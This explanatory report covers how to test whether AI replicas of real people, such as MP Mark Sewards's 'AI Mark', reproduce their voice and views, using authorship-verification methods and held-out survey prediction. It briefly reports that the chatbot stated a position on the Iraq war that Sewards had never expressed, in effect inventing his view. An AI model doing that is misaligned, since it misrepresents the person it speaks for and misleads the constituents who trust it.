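# Measuring whether a model faithfully represents a specific person's views and voice

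## What a replica of a person is and what there is to measure

A digital replica is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage) set up to write or answer as one specific, real person. Some researchers and companies call it a digital twin or a clone. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built one from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages, and more than 1,000 employees can consult it, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). During the 2026 US midterm campaign, firms sold candidates bots that text voters in the candidate's style and answer questions on police reform or taxes, as NPR reported in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

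Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley in England, put a replica of himself online in August 2025, as Min (2025) reported in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot*. Constituents could question "AI Mark" when his office was closed. Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that it combined a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, with his stances, his speeches, his typical answers to constituents' problems and a speech synthesiser. On launch day a journalist asked it about former Labour governments. It replied that Tony Blair's decision to enter the Iraq war had divided the party, hurt public trust and made Labour more cautious about military action abroad, according to PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He explained that the chatbot was drawing on his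 policy positions and on other responses he had given it during set-up.

That answer could be right or wrong in two separate respects: whether Sewards would have put it that way, and whether he thinks it.

| | His views | Not his views |
|---|---|---|
| **His voice** | The constituent gets what Sewards would have said | The constituent gets a convincing Sewards taking a position he does not hold |
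| **Not his voice** | The constituent gets his position in the prose of a press release | The constituent gets somebody else's opinion under his name |

A convincing voice with the wrong views is probably the most harmful of these, because nothing in the phrasing would make a constituent suspicious. No outsider could tell which of these cases the Iraq answer was, because there was no public statement to compare it with. Only Sewards could check it, and he may never have formed a settled opinion on the subject, in which case the chatbot had invented a view for him.

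A replica can also decline to answer. AI Mark often refused to give its MP's personal opinions, and after thousands of conversations Sewards tightened the restrictions until it responded only to key phrases. A refusal doesn't misstate the person's views, but a replica that refuses nearly everything doesn't represent them either. A test that counts only wrong answers wouldn't penalize those refusals.

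### Voice and views

A person's views are what they believe, prefer and would decide. Voice here means how they express things in writing, through word choice, grammar, punctuation and tone. It doesn't include how they sound, so it doesn't cover cases like Sewards, who thought his synthesised speech was sometimes too posh.

The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley reported from committee in June 2026, defines a "digital replica" as a highly realistic computer-generated representation of someone's voice or visual likeness in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. A text bot that wrote exactly like a senator would seem to fall outside that definition. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the outline of a bill from the British MP Chi Onwurah, is closer to this report's subject. Its provisional definition of a digital twin covers simulated "cognitive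 performance" as well as appearance, and lists personality, values and preferences among the characteristics a twin may have.

To get a person's voice right, a replica has to reproduce their idiolect, which is the linguists' term for the language habits peculiar to one person. An idiolect includes vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, and in writing also spelling, punctuation and the use of emojis. People are somewhat aware of their own. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had groups of friends try to impersonate one another in text chats and then asked them how they told each other apart. One participant named punctuation and capital letters, and another described their own writing as a little more formal than the others', with no shorthand.

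The split between voice and views is a common simplification. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for replicas, divides fidelity into what a person says, which covers consistent opinions, recall of the person's past and reasoning, and how they say it, which covers vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. Memory doesn't fit neatly into either voice or views. Knowing where somebody went to school is neither a belief nor a style, yet a replica that gets it wrong will not convince an old classmate. Some word choices also belong to both. An American who writes "death tax" where others write "estate tax" shows both a habit of vocabulary and a political opinion.

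### Group personas and personal assistants

Two other kinds of system look like replicas but need different tests. One is a persona that represents a group. A researcher tells a model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican, and uses many such personas to estimate how a population would respond. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a similar system that needs no interviews with individuals or individual training records. One measure of its success is how closely the spread of simulated answers matches that of real survey answers. A simulation can do well on this measure without accurately representing any particular person.

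A group description reveals little about the group's individual members. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model only the demographic details of each of 1,052 US adults and had it predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model was right 60.4% of the time, while giving everybody the sample's most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3% of the time. Plenty of Labour MPs could have given AI Mark's reply on Iraq, so even if Sewards agreed with every word, it would be weak evidence that the chatbot had captured anything about him in particular.

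A replica is also easy to confuse with an assistant that adapts to its user's tastes. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish agents customised for a person from agents that replicate the person. The two should behave differently when the person has a bad habit. For example, someone who writes rambling emails may want an assistant that writes short ones, but a replica of that person should ramble. User satisfaction is therefore a reasonable score for the assistant but a misleading one for the replica.

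### Three ways to build one

The simplest method puts material about the person into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it produces an answer. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each participant for about two hours, which yielded transcripts averaging 6,491 words. To ask a replica a question, they put the whole transcript into the prompt, told the model to imitate the participant, and added the question. The same model could answer as a different participant when given a different transcript. To imitate voice, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) prompted the model with a typical stretch of 15 to 38 chat messages, which each person being imitated had chosen from their own. The choice of material matters a good deal, because a long interview is rich in opinions but records how a person talks to an interviewer, while a page of chat shows how they type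 but may contain hardly any opinions.

A decade of messages is usually too much to put in a prompt, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one question. Retrieval deals with this by searching the archive afresh each time. Wellyanto and colleagues built such a replica of their lead author from 434,085 messages, sent and received between 2013 and 2024. It works as follows:

1. Software cuts the old conversations into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and stores each chunk with a list of numbers that encodes its meaning.
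2. When a new message arrives in the live chat, the system encodes the chat in the same way and finds the 50 stored chunks closest to it.
3. It places those chunks in the prompt, next to the author's personality scores, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and the chat so far.
4. The model writes a reply, which appears on screen at a human typing speed.

Old messages made up about 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens in each prompt. Retrieving these messages is the weak point. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated memories, so they had a model summarise the archive into events, then groups of related events, then general themes. Their system starts from the themes and works down to the details it needs.

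Fine-tuning continues a model's training on one person's writing, adjusting its weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. Shi and colleagues took the message histories of the people they wanted to imitate, split them into conversations wherever there was a gap of more than six hours, and filtered out repetitive or lopsided exchanges. Each training example was a conversation up to some point, followed by the reply the person actually sent. Training adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. The researchers used a variant called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and the computing cost less than $5. The fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Shi and colleagues suspect this is because friends often text about things that have just happened outside the chat, and a model trained only on the messages has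 no access to those events.

Builders can combine these methods, and there is some evidence that they improve different aspects of a replica. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several replicas of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages, all on the same model, and had seven of the volunteer's friends rank the replies by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter most, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. When asked about films, the fine-tuned version gave a short, casual answer in the volunteer's manner, while the retrieval version named a specific favourite in less individual phrasing. Versions that combined the two methods ranked highest. The study covers one volunteer and one fairly small model, so this pattern may not hold everywhere,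 but it suggests that voice and views can come from different parts of a system and that a builder can improve one without changing the other.

### The person also varies

People's answers vary over time, although all of this assumes a fixed person to compare the replica with. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same survey questions again two weeks later, the participants matched their own earlier answers on the General Social Survey 79.5% of the time. This figure is their test-retest consistency.

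Some people give different answers on the two occasions because they misread a question or tick the wrong box. Others have no firm opinion and form a new one each time, and a few really do change their minds within a fortnight. A replica that matched all of a person's first answers would therefore reproduce some accidents, which is why researchers often divide a replica's agreement with its person by the person's agreement with themselves, a ratio known as normalised accuracy. Consistency also varies with the type of question. In the same study, personality scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement), but answers to survey questions with ranked options correlated at only 0.76. The 79.5% figure is an average over one set of questions, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a different set, let alone to a question like the one about Iraq.

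A person's voice varies mostly with who they are writing to. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used contains messages to 2,949 friends, family members, coworkers and dating matches, and few people write to all of those groups in the same way. Their search ranked old messages by similarity of meaning, so a line the person once wrote to a date could be used as an example for a message to a coworker. Du and colleagues handle the problem by scoring replies to social media posts separately from replies in longer conversations.

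Voice also changes over the years. Guo and colleagues gave their best replica more and more of the volunteer's history, starting with the most recent year. Its wording moved closer to the volunteer's real replies until they had added about eight years, then stopped improving and got slightly worse. They attribute this to outdated habits in the oldest messages, which seems plausible, though the reversal was small and came from a single archive. A claim that a replica is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when the person was writing and to whom.

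### Four views of the test

People who work on replicas, or worry about them, disagree about how to test them. Some would accept a replica if authorship verification methods, which assess whether two texts have the same author, attributed its writing to the person. Others would put the same questions to the replica and the person and count how often the answers agree. Others would test whether friends, relatives and colleagues take the replica for the person they know. And some think resemblance is the wrong thing to test, because only a person's authorization entitles anyone or anything to speak for them.

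## Judging a replica by whether authorship tests accept its writing

Forensic linguists help courts decide who wrote a threatening letter, a will or a suicide note. In authorship verification, they compare a disputed text with texts that a person certainly wrote, to test whether it matches that person's writing habits. To test a replica, they can treat its output as the disputed text.

This test relies on habits that writers hardly notice. Function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "which", hold sentences together and carry little content, so a writer needs them whatever the subject. In *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) attribute these habits to procedural memory, the kind of memory behind skills and routines. A phrase that somebody writes often enough becomes a single unit, which they produce without thinking. Practically every English speaker has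 "of the" as a unit, but where one academic has "it is known that", another has "it is well established that". Which phrases become units depends on what a person has heard, read and written, so Nini and colleagues expect no two people to have quite the same set. They compare a person's grammar to handwriting or gait.

A murder case shows how hard such habits are to fake. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world, then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he copied the habit. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) reports that the linguists who examined the emails could tell that the two of them used semicolons for different grammatical purposes. He also used semicolons more often in the forged emails than Debbie did in her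 own, according to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026).

Authorship tests don't depend on anyone's opinion, so a tester doesn't need the person to fill in questionnaires or their friends to chat with the replica. The tests can also be used on a replica of someone who has died. Another tester using the same texts and settings will get nearly the same score.

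### Burrows's Delta

The simplest of the standard methods needs only word counts. The literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta in the early 2000s, and Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, call it the most established measure in their field. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the most frequent words in a collection of texts by many authors (Burrows used 150), and work out how large a share of each text every one of those words makes up.
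2. Turn each share into a z-score by subtracting the word's average share across the collection and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the share varies from text to text. A z-score of 0.8 means that a writer uses the word more than average, by 0.8 standard deviations.
3. For each word, take the difference between the z-scores of the two texts, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all the words.

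In symbols, with z for the scores of one text, z′ for those of the other and n for the number of words, Delta = (|z₁ − z′₁| + |z₂ − z′₂| + … + |zₙ − z′ₙ|) / n. Here is an invented example with three words:

| | "but" | "which" | "so" | Delta from the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The person** | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.5 | |
| **Text one** | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.3 |
| **Text two** | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | (1.2 + 1.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 1.1 |

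Text one uses "but" often and "which" rarely, as the person does, while text two does the opposite. The z-scores keep a very common word like "the" from outweighing all the others. When Evert and colleagues left out the z-scores, words ranked below about the hundredth in frequency made almost no difference to the result.

A Delta of 0.3 means little until the tester has a same-author threshold, the distance below which the test attributes two texts to one author. Suppose the person's own emails typically lie 0.5 apart and other people's lie 0.9 from them. A threshold of 0.7 would then accept text one and reject text two. Real same-author and different-author distances overlap, though. Hoover, in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, describes Burrows's trial on 32 long poems, half of them by poets in his comparison set. Delta identified the right poet for 15 and correctly placed another 15 outside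 the set. Hoover then tested 20 American novels by authors from a set of 22, and under the best settings Delta picked the right author for 19. It missed an Ellen Glasgow novel from about ten years after her other two in the test. But some novels by authors in the set had higher Deltas than novels by outsiders, so no single threshold would have separated the two groups. Hoover concluded that Delta was better at suggesting the right author than at eliminating wrong ones. This is a problem for testing a replica, where the aim is to catch writing that isn't the person's.

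Later variants improved on these results. Evert and colleagues took 75 novels in each of three languages and found that Cosine Delta, which measures the angle between two lists of z-scores, grouped most of them correctly by author. They also admitted that nobody had a clear theory of why such measures work as well as they do. These studies all used novels, which differ greatly from chat messages, and Hoover's samples ran to about 25,000 words each.

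### The impostors method

Koppel and Winter's impostors method, published in 2014, replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison against other people's writing. As Nini and colleagues describe it, the tester gathers texts by "impostors", other people who could plausibly have written the disputed text. Software then repeatedly compares the disputed text with the person's writing and the impostors' writing, leaving out a random part of the features each time. If the replica's output is closer to the person's writing than to any impostor's in 83 rounds out of 100, it scores 0.83. The idea is that a chance resemblance will depend on a few features and disappear when they are left out, whereas a real author's text should stay close whichever features remain.

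Koppel and Winter got good results on texts as short as 500 words. They found that about 200 impostors from a web search could make up for a mismatch in genre, and that fewer were enough when the genre matched. Their features were the most frequent runs of four characters, including spaces. These runs are easy to count, but they reflect topic as well as style. For example, "f th" occurs in "if the", which reflects grammar, and in "grief therapy", which reflects topic.

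### Hiding the topic

Topic matters a good deal when the disputed text comes from a replica. AI Mark could draw on the stances and speeches of the MP Mark Sewards, so it would mention the same hospitals, bills and street names as he does even if its prose were nothing like his. A method that counted those words might attribute the text to him because of its subject matter alone.

Testers deal with this by content masking, which hides topical words before measuring. *POSNoise* (Halvani and Graner, 2020) keeps a fixed list of function words, contractions, linking phrases and empty verbs such as "get" and "do", along with punctuation and interjections like "hmm". It replaces most other words with a symbol for their part of speech. "I wrote to the minister about your hospital; I'll chase her on Monday" becomes "I VERB to the NOUN about your NOUN; I'll VERB her on NAME". The semicolon, the contraction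 and the word order remain. Masking also removes most of what the person was saying, so a pass on masked text is not direct evidence that a replica represents their views accurately.

An older technique replaced every uncommon word with asterisks. Halvani and Graner compared it with their own technique using six verification methods on seven collections of texts, and theirs gave better results in 34 of the 42 comparisons. The labels themselves may not matter much, because accuracy hardly changed when Nini and colleagues replaced them with plain asterisks in their own method but kept the same list of function words. Removing the masking altogether made that method less accurate on all twelve of their collections, by up to eight percentage points. This is good evidence for the forensic linguists' central claim, because the method recognised authors better without the words a casual reader would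 notice first.

### LambdaG

That method is LambdaG. It estimates how much better the person's own grammar predicts a text than other people's grammar does:

1. Mask the disputed text, the person's known writing and a reference collection of writing by other people.
2. Build a grammar model from the person's masked writing. This is a statistical table of how probable each word, symbol or punctuation mark is after the ones before it, looking back up to nine places.
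3. Build a set of reference models in the same way, each from a random sample of other people's sentences as large as the person's sample. Nini and colleagues used 100 of these and found that 30 were enough.
4. For every item in the disputed text, divide its probability under the person's model by its probability under a reference model, and take the logarithm. Average this over the reference models.
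5. Add up the results for the whole text.

Barlow and colleagues illustrate the calculation with "the cow jumped over the moon", which masking turns into "the N V over the N". Suppose the person's model gives "over" a probability of 0.06 at that point and the reference models give it 0.02. The word is three times as probable in the person's model, so it adds log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48, to the score. A word that is less probable in the person's model lowers the score. A word that is equally probable in both adds nothing, so a phrase everybody writes, such as "of the", hardly affects the score.

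The twelve collections contained equal numbers of same-author and different-author cases, so guessing would have been right half the time. LambdaG was the most accurate method on seven collections and second on another four. It was right 95.5% of the time on chat logs and 90.6% on emails, but only 70.5% on Reuters news articles. One reason for the low figure may be that editors had often reworked the articles. A replica of a politician raises the same difficulty, since staff may have drafted the speeches used as the politician's known writing.

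An analyst can also see how much each word contributes to a LambdaG score. One revealing sequence in a chat log was "she didn't" at the start of a message. Only two other authors in the collection used this ordinary-looking phrase, and neither started a sentence with it.

### Style embeddings

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts by the same author have lists that lie close together. The network learns which features to use from many pairs of texts, so nobody has to choose them in advance. Training moves the two lists in a pair closer together if the texts share an author and farther apart if they don't. To test a replica, software computes one list for the person's writing and one for the replica's, then measures the angle between them.

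LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is one of the best-known networks of this kind. The version that Nini and colleagues tested was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. It encodes short passages from different parts of a text and combines the results into a list of 512 numbers. STAR (Style Transformer for Authorship Representations) works on the same principle, and its developers tested it on social media posts across different topics.

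People tend to write about the same things repeatedly, so a network can learn to recognise authors by their subjects. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) describes another style embedding whose training was meant to prevent this. It was trained on sets of three Reddit posts. Two were by the same author but from different conversations, and the third was by a different author but from the same conversation as one of the first two. The network had to place the two posts by the same author closer together than the two on the same subject.

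Topic still seems to affect LUAR's judgments. LUAR was right on 81% of the news cases with the original words and 58% with masked words. On a collection of question-and-answer posts designed so that topic did not predict author, it did better on masked text (68%) than on the original words (61%). Some of the drop on news probably comes from the masking itself, because masked text is unlike anything LUAR was first trained on. The reversal is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that LUAR relied partly on topic in the news articles. An analyst can't check this directly, because LUAR's 512 numbers don't correspond to identifiable writing habits.

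### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A Delta of 0.3, an impostors score of 0.83 and an angle between two embeddings are on different scales, and none of them measures how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists measure that with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the person wrote the text divided by its probability if someone else did. A ratio of 20 means the observed match is 20 times as probable if the person is the author, while a ratio of 1 means the match doesn't favor either possibility.

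Converting a score to a likelihood ratio requires calibration. Barlow and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts. If it rains on only 60% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, the forecasts are too confident and need adjusting. Raw LambdaG scores are also overconfident, but much more so. They look like logarithms of likelihood ratios, so a score of 4 ought to mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the person wrote the text than if someone else did. But many raw scores lie between 50 and 100, and one was above 3,300. Barlow and colleagues think the cause is repetition, because the method counts every recurrence of a habit as new evidence.

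The usual remedy is logistic regression. The analyst collects pairs of texts whose authorship is certain, some by the same author and some by different authors, and scores each pair with the method. The analyst then fits two numbers, a and b, so that a + b × score best matches the known answers. This formula converts the disputed text's score into a log-likelihood ratio.

To check the result on further pairs, analysts compute the log-likelihood-ratio cost. The penalty is log₂(1 + 1/LR) for a same-author pair and log₂(1 + LR) for a different-author pair, where LR is the likelihood ratio. The final figure is the average of the mean penalties for the two kinds of pair. A ratio of 20 adds a penalty of only 0.07 when the two texts share an author, but 4.4 when they don't. A method that always returned a ratio of 1 would get a final figure of 1, so anything higher is worse than having no method.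 Raw LambdaG scores gave values between 1.6 and 18 on the twelve collections. After calibration, the values ran from 0.25 on chat logs to 0.89 on academic papers, so even a calibrated result is very weak evidence of who wrote an academic paper.

A likelihood ratio is still not the probability that the person wrote the text. That also depends on the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looked at the style:

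posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a constituent produces an offensive message and the MP says that his chatbot wrote it. If the other evidence puts the odds that the MP wrote it himself at 1 to 4, multiplying them by a ratio of 20 gives 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If the odds had started at 1 to 100, the same ratio would give 1 to 5, or 17%. The linguist supplies only that ratio. As Nini and colleagues explain, an expert witness cannot know the prior odds, and must not state the posterior odds, because deciding the case is the court's job.

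A tester already knows that the person didn't write the replica's output, so prior odds are irrelevant and the likelihood ratio simply measures how good the imitation is. The sensible comparison is with the ratios the same method gives for the person's own writing, using texts the builder kept out of the replica. If the person's emails mostly get ratios between 5 and 200 and the replica's mostly fall below 1, the replica has failed. A single replica email with a ratio of 20 would prove little, since a method that is right 90% of the time will also accept some strangers' writing.

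### Where the tests can mislead

Short texts are the most obvious difficulty. Barlow and colleagues ran LambdaG on samples of text messages from 100 to 500 tokens long. With only 100 tokens of known writing, the cost was above 0.9 under every form of calibration they tried. The results became useful once each of the two texts being compared had about 200 tokens, and with thousands of tokens of email the cost fell close to zero. A replica's builder usually has plenty of the person's writing, but the replica's replies may be ten words long. A tester can join a few hundred replies into one text, but the score then reflects the replica's average message and can't be used to pick out one the person would never have sent.

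Genre is harder to control, because it changes the comparison writers' habits as well as the person's. Nini and colleagues cite an experiment with the impostors method on chat logs, where accuracy was 0.92 when the impostors' texts were also chat logs, 0.74 when they were blogs, and 0.54 when they were business emails or academic articles. LambdaG was less affected, but its accuracy on chat logs still fell by 0.27 when academic papers served as the reference. The accuracy of style embeddings also varies by genre. Abbas gave one a passage by a human author and two continuations, one by the same author and one by a language model, and had it pick the continuation more similar to the passage. It was right every time on podcast transcripts and 55% of the time on academic prose, where guessing would give 50%. For some replicas, there is no matching genre. Sewards has written speeches and letters,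 but never a chatbot's replies to strangers.

The choice of comparison population can change the result even when the genre is right. If the "someone else" in the likelihood ratio is a typical American forum user, a text with British grammar and a parliamentary manner will look distinctive, and the ratio for Sewards will be high. The same text might score just as high as an imitation of the MP in the next constituency. If the reference population is other Labour MPs, only the habits that set Sewards apart from his colleagues count. This test is harder and more relevant to a replica of one particular person. Analysts also have to choose whether to pair the disputed text or the person's known writing with other authors' writing for calibration. Barlow and colleagues note that these choices lead to systematically different ratios, and that there is little research on which is best.

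The most serious problem for replicas is that analysts calibrate these methods on human writers, so the "someone else" is always another person, never a language model. Zeng and Nini found that LUAR and STAR rejected a model's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by the wrong human, and they suspect that the two networks were partly detecting machine text. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than human writing. A low ratio could therefore mean that the replica failed to reproduce the person's habits, or that it reproduced them and added some of its own. A builder would want to know which, because the two faults need different repairs.

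An authorship test can also wrongly accept a replica. The argument that grammar is hard to fake applies to human imitators, who can copy only what they notice. Fine-tuning isn't limited in this way, because it trains a model to predict each of the person's words, whether "hospital" or "of". LambdaG scores a text by how well a model of the person's grammar predicts it, which is close to what fine-tuning optimizes. A builder could also use a verification method's scores as feedback until the replica passed, a tactic that Zeng and Nini expect from more sophisticated impersonators. Passing would then be weak evidence of fidelity, so a tester should use a method that wasn't used to build the replica.

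A replica can also score well by crudely exaggerating a person's habits. In raw LambdaG, every extra semicolon in Starbuck's emails could have added to the evidence that Debbie wrote them. Barlow and colleagues propose multiplying the score by the share of items that occur only once in the masked text, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts. Across fifteen collections, this did better than logistic regression in about 45% of tests, and it needs no calibration data. But it can't turn a positive score into a negative one, so a caricature would still count in the replica's favour, though by less.

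### What forensic practitioners reply

Practitioners know about most of these problems and validate a method before relying on it. The analyst assembles pairs of texts that resemble the case in length, genre and type of writer, and measures the cost on those pairs. If the cost is close to 1, the method can't help and the analyst should say so. Calibration also helps when the evidence is weak, because a short or mismatched text should produce a ratio near 1 instead of a confident mistake. Nini and colleagues tested this by running LambdaG on each of their twelve collections with every other collection as the reference. Bad matches made the results less informative, but the cost never rose above 1.

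They would add that the analyst's judgement is open to inspection. Barlow and colleagues expect an expert to justify every choice of data in the report to the court, where an opposing expert can challenge it. This takes time, and suitable texts may be hard to find because few people leave behind many texts of some kinds, such as threatening letters.

The reply is convincing on length, genre and population, and replica testers are better placed than courts to act on it because they can often hold back years of the person's genuine messages and generate as much replica text as they like. The reply is less convincing on machine writing, because validating a method on human texts doesn't show how it handles a model's writing. To test that, they need replicas of other people, built in the same way on the same underlying model. If the method rates the Sewards replica as closer to Sewards's own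 writing than replicas of a dozen other MPs, the difference can't come from the marks of machine writing, which all the replicas share.

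## Judging a replica by whether it gives the person's answers

An authorship test on masked text reveals little about a person's opinions. A tester who cares about views can instead put the same questions to the person and the replica and count how often the answers match. A match means nothing if the builder supplied that very answer, because the model could copy it from its prompt. The usual solution is held-out prediction, which is how statisticians test most predictive models:

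1. The person answers a long list of questions, sometimes after an interview.
2. The builder makes the replica from the interview and some of the answers, and keeps the other answers back.
3. The tester asks the replica the held-back questions, with the wording and answer options that the person saw.
4. The tester compares the two sets of answers.
5. A few weeks later the person answers the questions again, which gives their test-retest consistency.

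The main argument for this test is that it resembles how people use replicas. For example, a journalist asked AI Mark about a war that Sewards had never discussed in public. The replica has no recorded answer to a held-out question either, but the tester does. The score doesn't depend on how well the replica writes or whether a judge finds it convincing. A builder can also break the score down by subject and find that a replica is reliable on religion, say, but poor on taxation.

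The test also has drawbacks. It takes hours of the person's time and doesn't measure voice. Testers usually ask each question only once, so the results don't show whether the replica would keep to its answer if somebody argued with it.

### What an interview adds

Park and colleagues ran this test on the 1,052 adults they had interviewed. Their AI interviewer asked about life history, work, health, money and politics, following a script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The participants then answered multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, 150 of which the researchers scored. The first version of the paper used the model GPT-4o, and the latest, from November 2026, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A replica's answer counts as right only if it is exactly the option the person chose.

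| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **The sample's most common answer** | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| **Demographic details** | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| **The person's other survey answers** | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| **The interview** | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| **Interview and survey answers** | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| **The person's own answers two weeks later** | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Using an interview instead of a demographic description therefore raises the score by about nine percentage points. Most of the gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript (67.1%) or replaced the transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's wording (68.7%). The model evidently relied much more on what people had said than on how they had said it.

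Some answers were already in the transcripts. Park and colleagues had a model read 200 of the interviews and label each question by whether the transcript contained or implied the answer. On average, a transcript contained the answer to 10.5% of the questions and implied the answer to another 31%. One participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, so the model could infer that this person had no supervisor at work. Another described themselves as very liberal, which the model used to infer their view of the death penalty. The second inference is much riskier, because plenty of liberals support the death penalty.

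The survey average also mixes facts with opinions. On 35 questions about facts and behaviour, the replicas built from both sources matched the person's answers 81% of the time, close to the 85% rate at which people repeated their own answers. On 67 questions about politics and voting, the figures were 71% and 78%. Demographic replicas scored 65% on the factual questions and 62% on the political ones, so the extra material closed about 80% of the gap between demographic replicas and people's own consistency on facts, but only about 56% on politics. The politics figure is more relevant to a replica of a politician.

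A person's views also include what they would decide, and the interviews did not help predict those decisions. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one in which they chose how much of $5 to give to a stranger. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, the replicas built from both sources were off by 0.29 on average. Using the sample's average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' repeated choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A replica can reproduce what somebody says about generosity without predicting how much they will give, which is a reason for caution before letting one vote or spend on that person's behalf.

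### Normalised accuracy

The last column of the table gives normalised accuracy. If a replica matches 68% of a person's answers, and that person gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, the normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. Dividing by the person's own consistency lets us compare results across questionnaires that people answer with different levels of consistency.

Normalised accuracy is easy to misread. Always picking the most popular option, which takes no knowledge of the person, scores 0.75 in the table, so a score of 0.85 does not mean the replica captured 85% of the person. Measuring the gain over that baseline is more informative. The most common answer is right 59.3% of the time and people repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time, which leaves 20.2 points that knowledge of the individual could add. The interview replicas gained 10.1 of those points (50%),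 the replicas with both sources gained 13.5 (67%), and the demographic replicas gained 1.1 (5%).

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.00. If a person has an 80% chance of ticking "agree" on any given day and a 20% chance of ticking "disagree", two of their answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A replica that always says "agree" will match the person 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. It scores above 1.00 because it always gives the person's more likely answer, while the person sometimes gives the other one. When Park and colleagues ran their replicas twice for 200 participants, the replicas with both sources gave the same answer 95% of the time, while those participants repeated theirs 80% of the time.

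A short wait before the second round can also lower the replica's normalised score, because people may remember their earlier answers and so be more consistent. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with reliability estimates from the survey's own long-running panels, which question the same people two years apart. Consistency was higher in the retest on 108 of 131 shared questions, so their benchmark is probably strict. In the latest version of the paper, they moved normalised accuracy to the supplement and printed the raw figures next to the retest figures, which is easier to interpret.

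### The Columbia mega-study

Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500 in 2025 as a public dataset for building and testing replicas. It contains 2,058 US adults' answers to more than 500 questions, which took each person nearly two and a half hours over four surveys. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report that its replicas were 71.7% accurate on held-out questions, or 87.7% of people's test-retest consistency. This looks similar to Park and colleagues' result, but Toubia's team had not compared their replicas with simpler ones built from demographics alone, so nobody could tell how much of the 71.7% came from knowing the individual.

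Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Columbia University that included Toubia, then made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people in the dataset back for 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, and 1,784 took part. The questions ranged from whether they would share a particular news article to what they thought of algorithms that screen job applicants. Replicas running on GPT-4.1 answered the same questions.

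The measure of accuracy gives partial credit. It is one minus the distance between the two answers divided by the length of the scale, so if the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. This makes random answers look respectable, and the sensible way to read the results is to ask how much of the gap between random and perfect each kind of replica closed:

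| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Mean correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 500 answers** | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |
| **14 demographic details** | 0.746 | 32% | 0.145 |
| **Nothing** | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| **Random answers, no model** | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |

For the first row, the calculation is (0.748 − 0.629) / (1 − 0.629) = 0.119 / 0.371 = 0.32. People don't repeat their own answers perfectly, so the attainable gap is smaller than 0.371 and all the shares should be somewhat higher, but this doesn't change how the rows compare. The model with no information about anybody achieved 0.105 of the 0.119 that the full replicas gained over random answers. Giving it over 500 of each participant's answers added the other 0.014. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the full replicas and the demographic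 ones.

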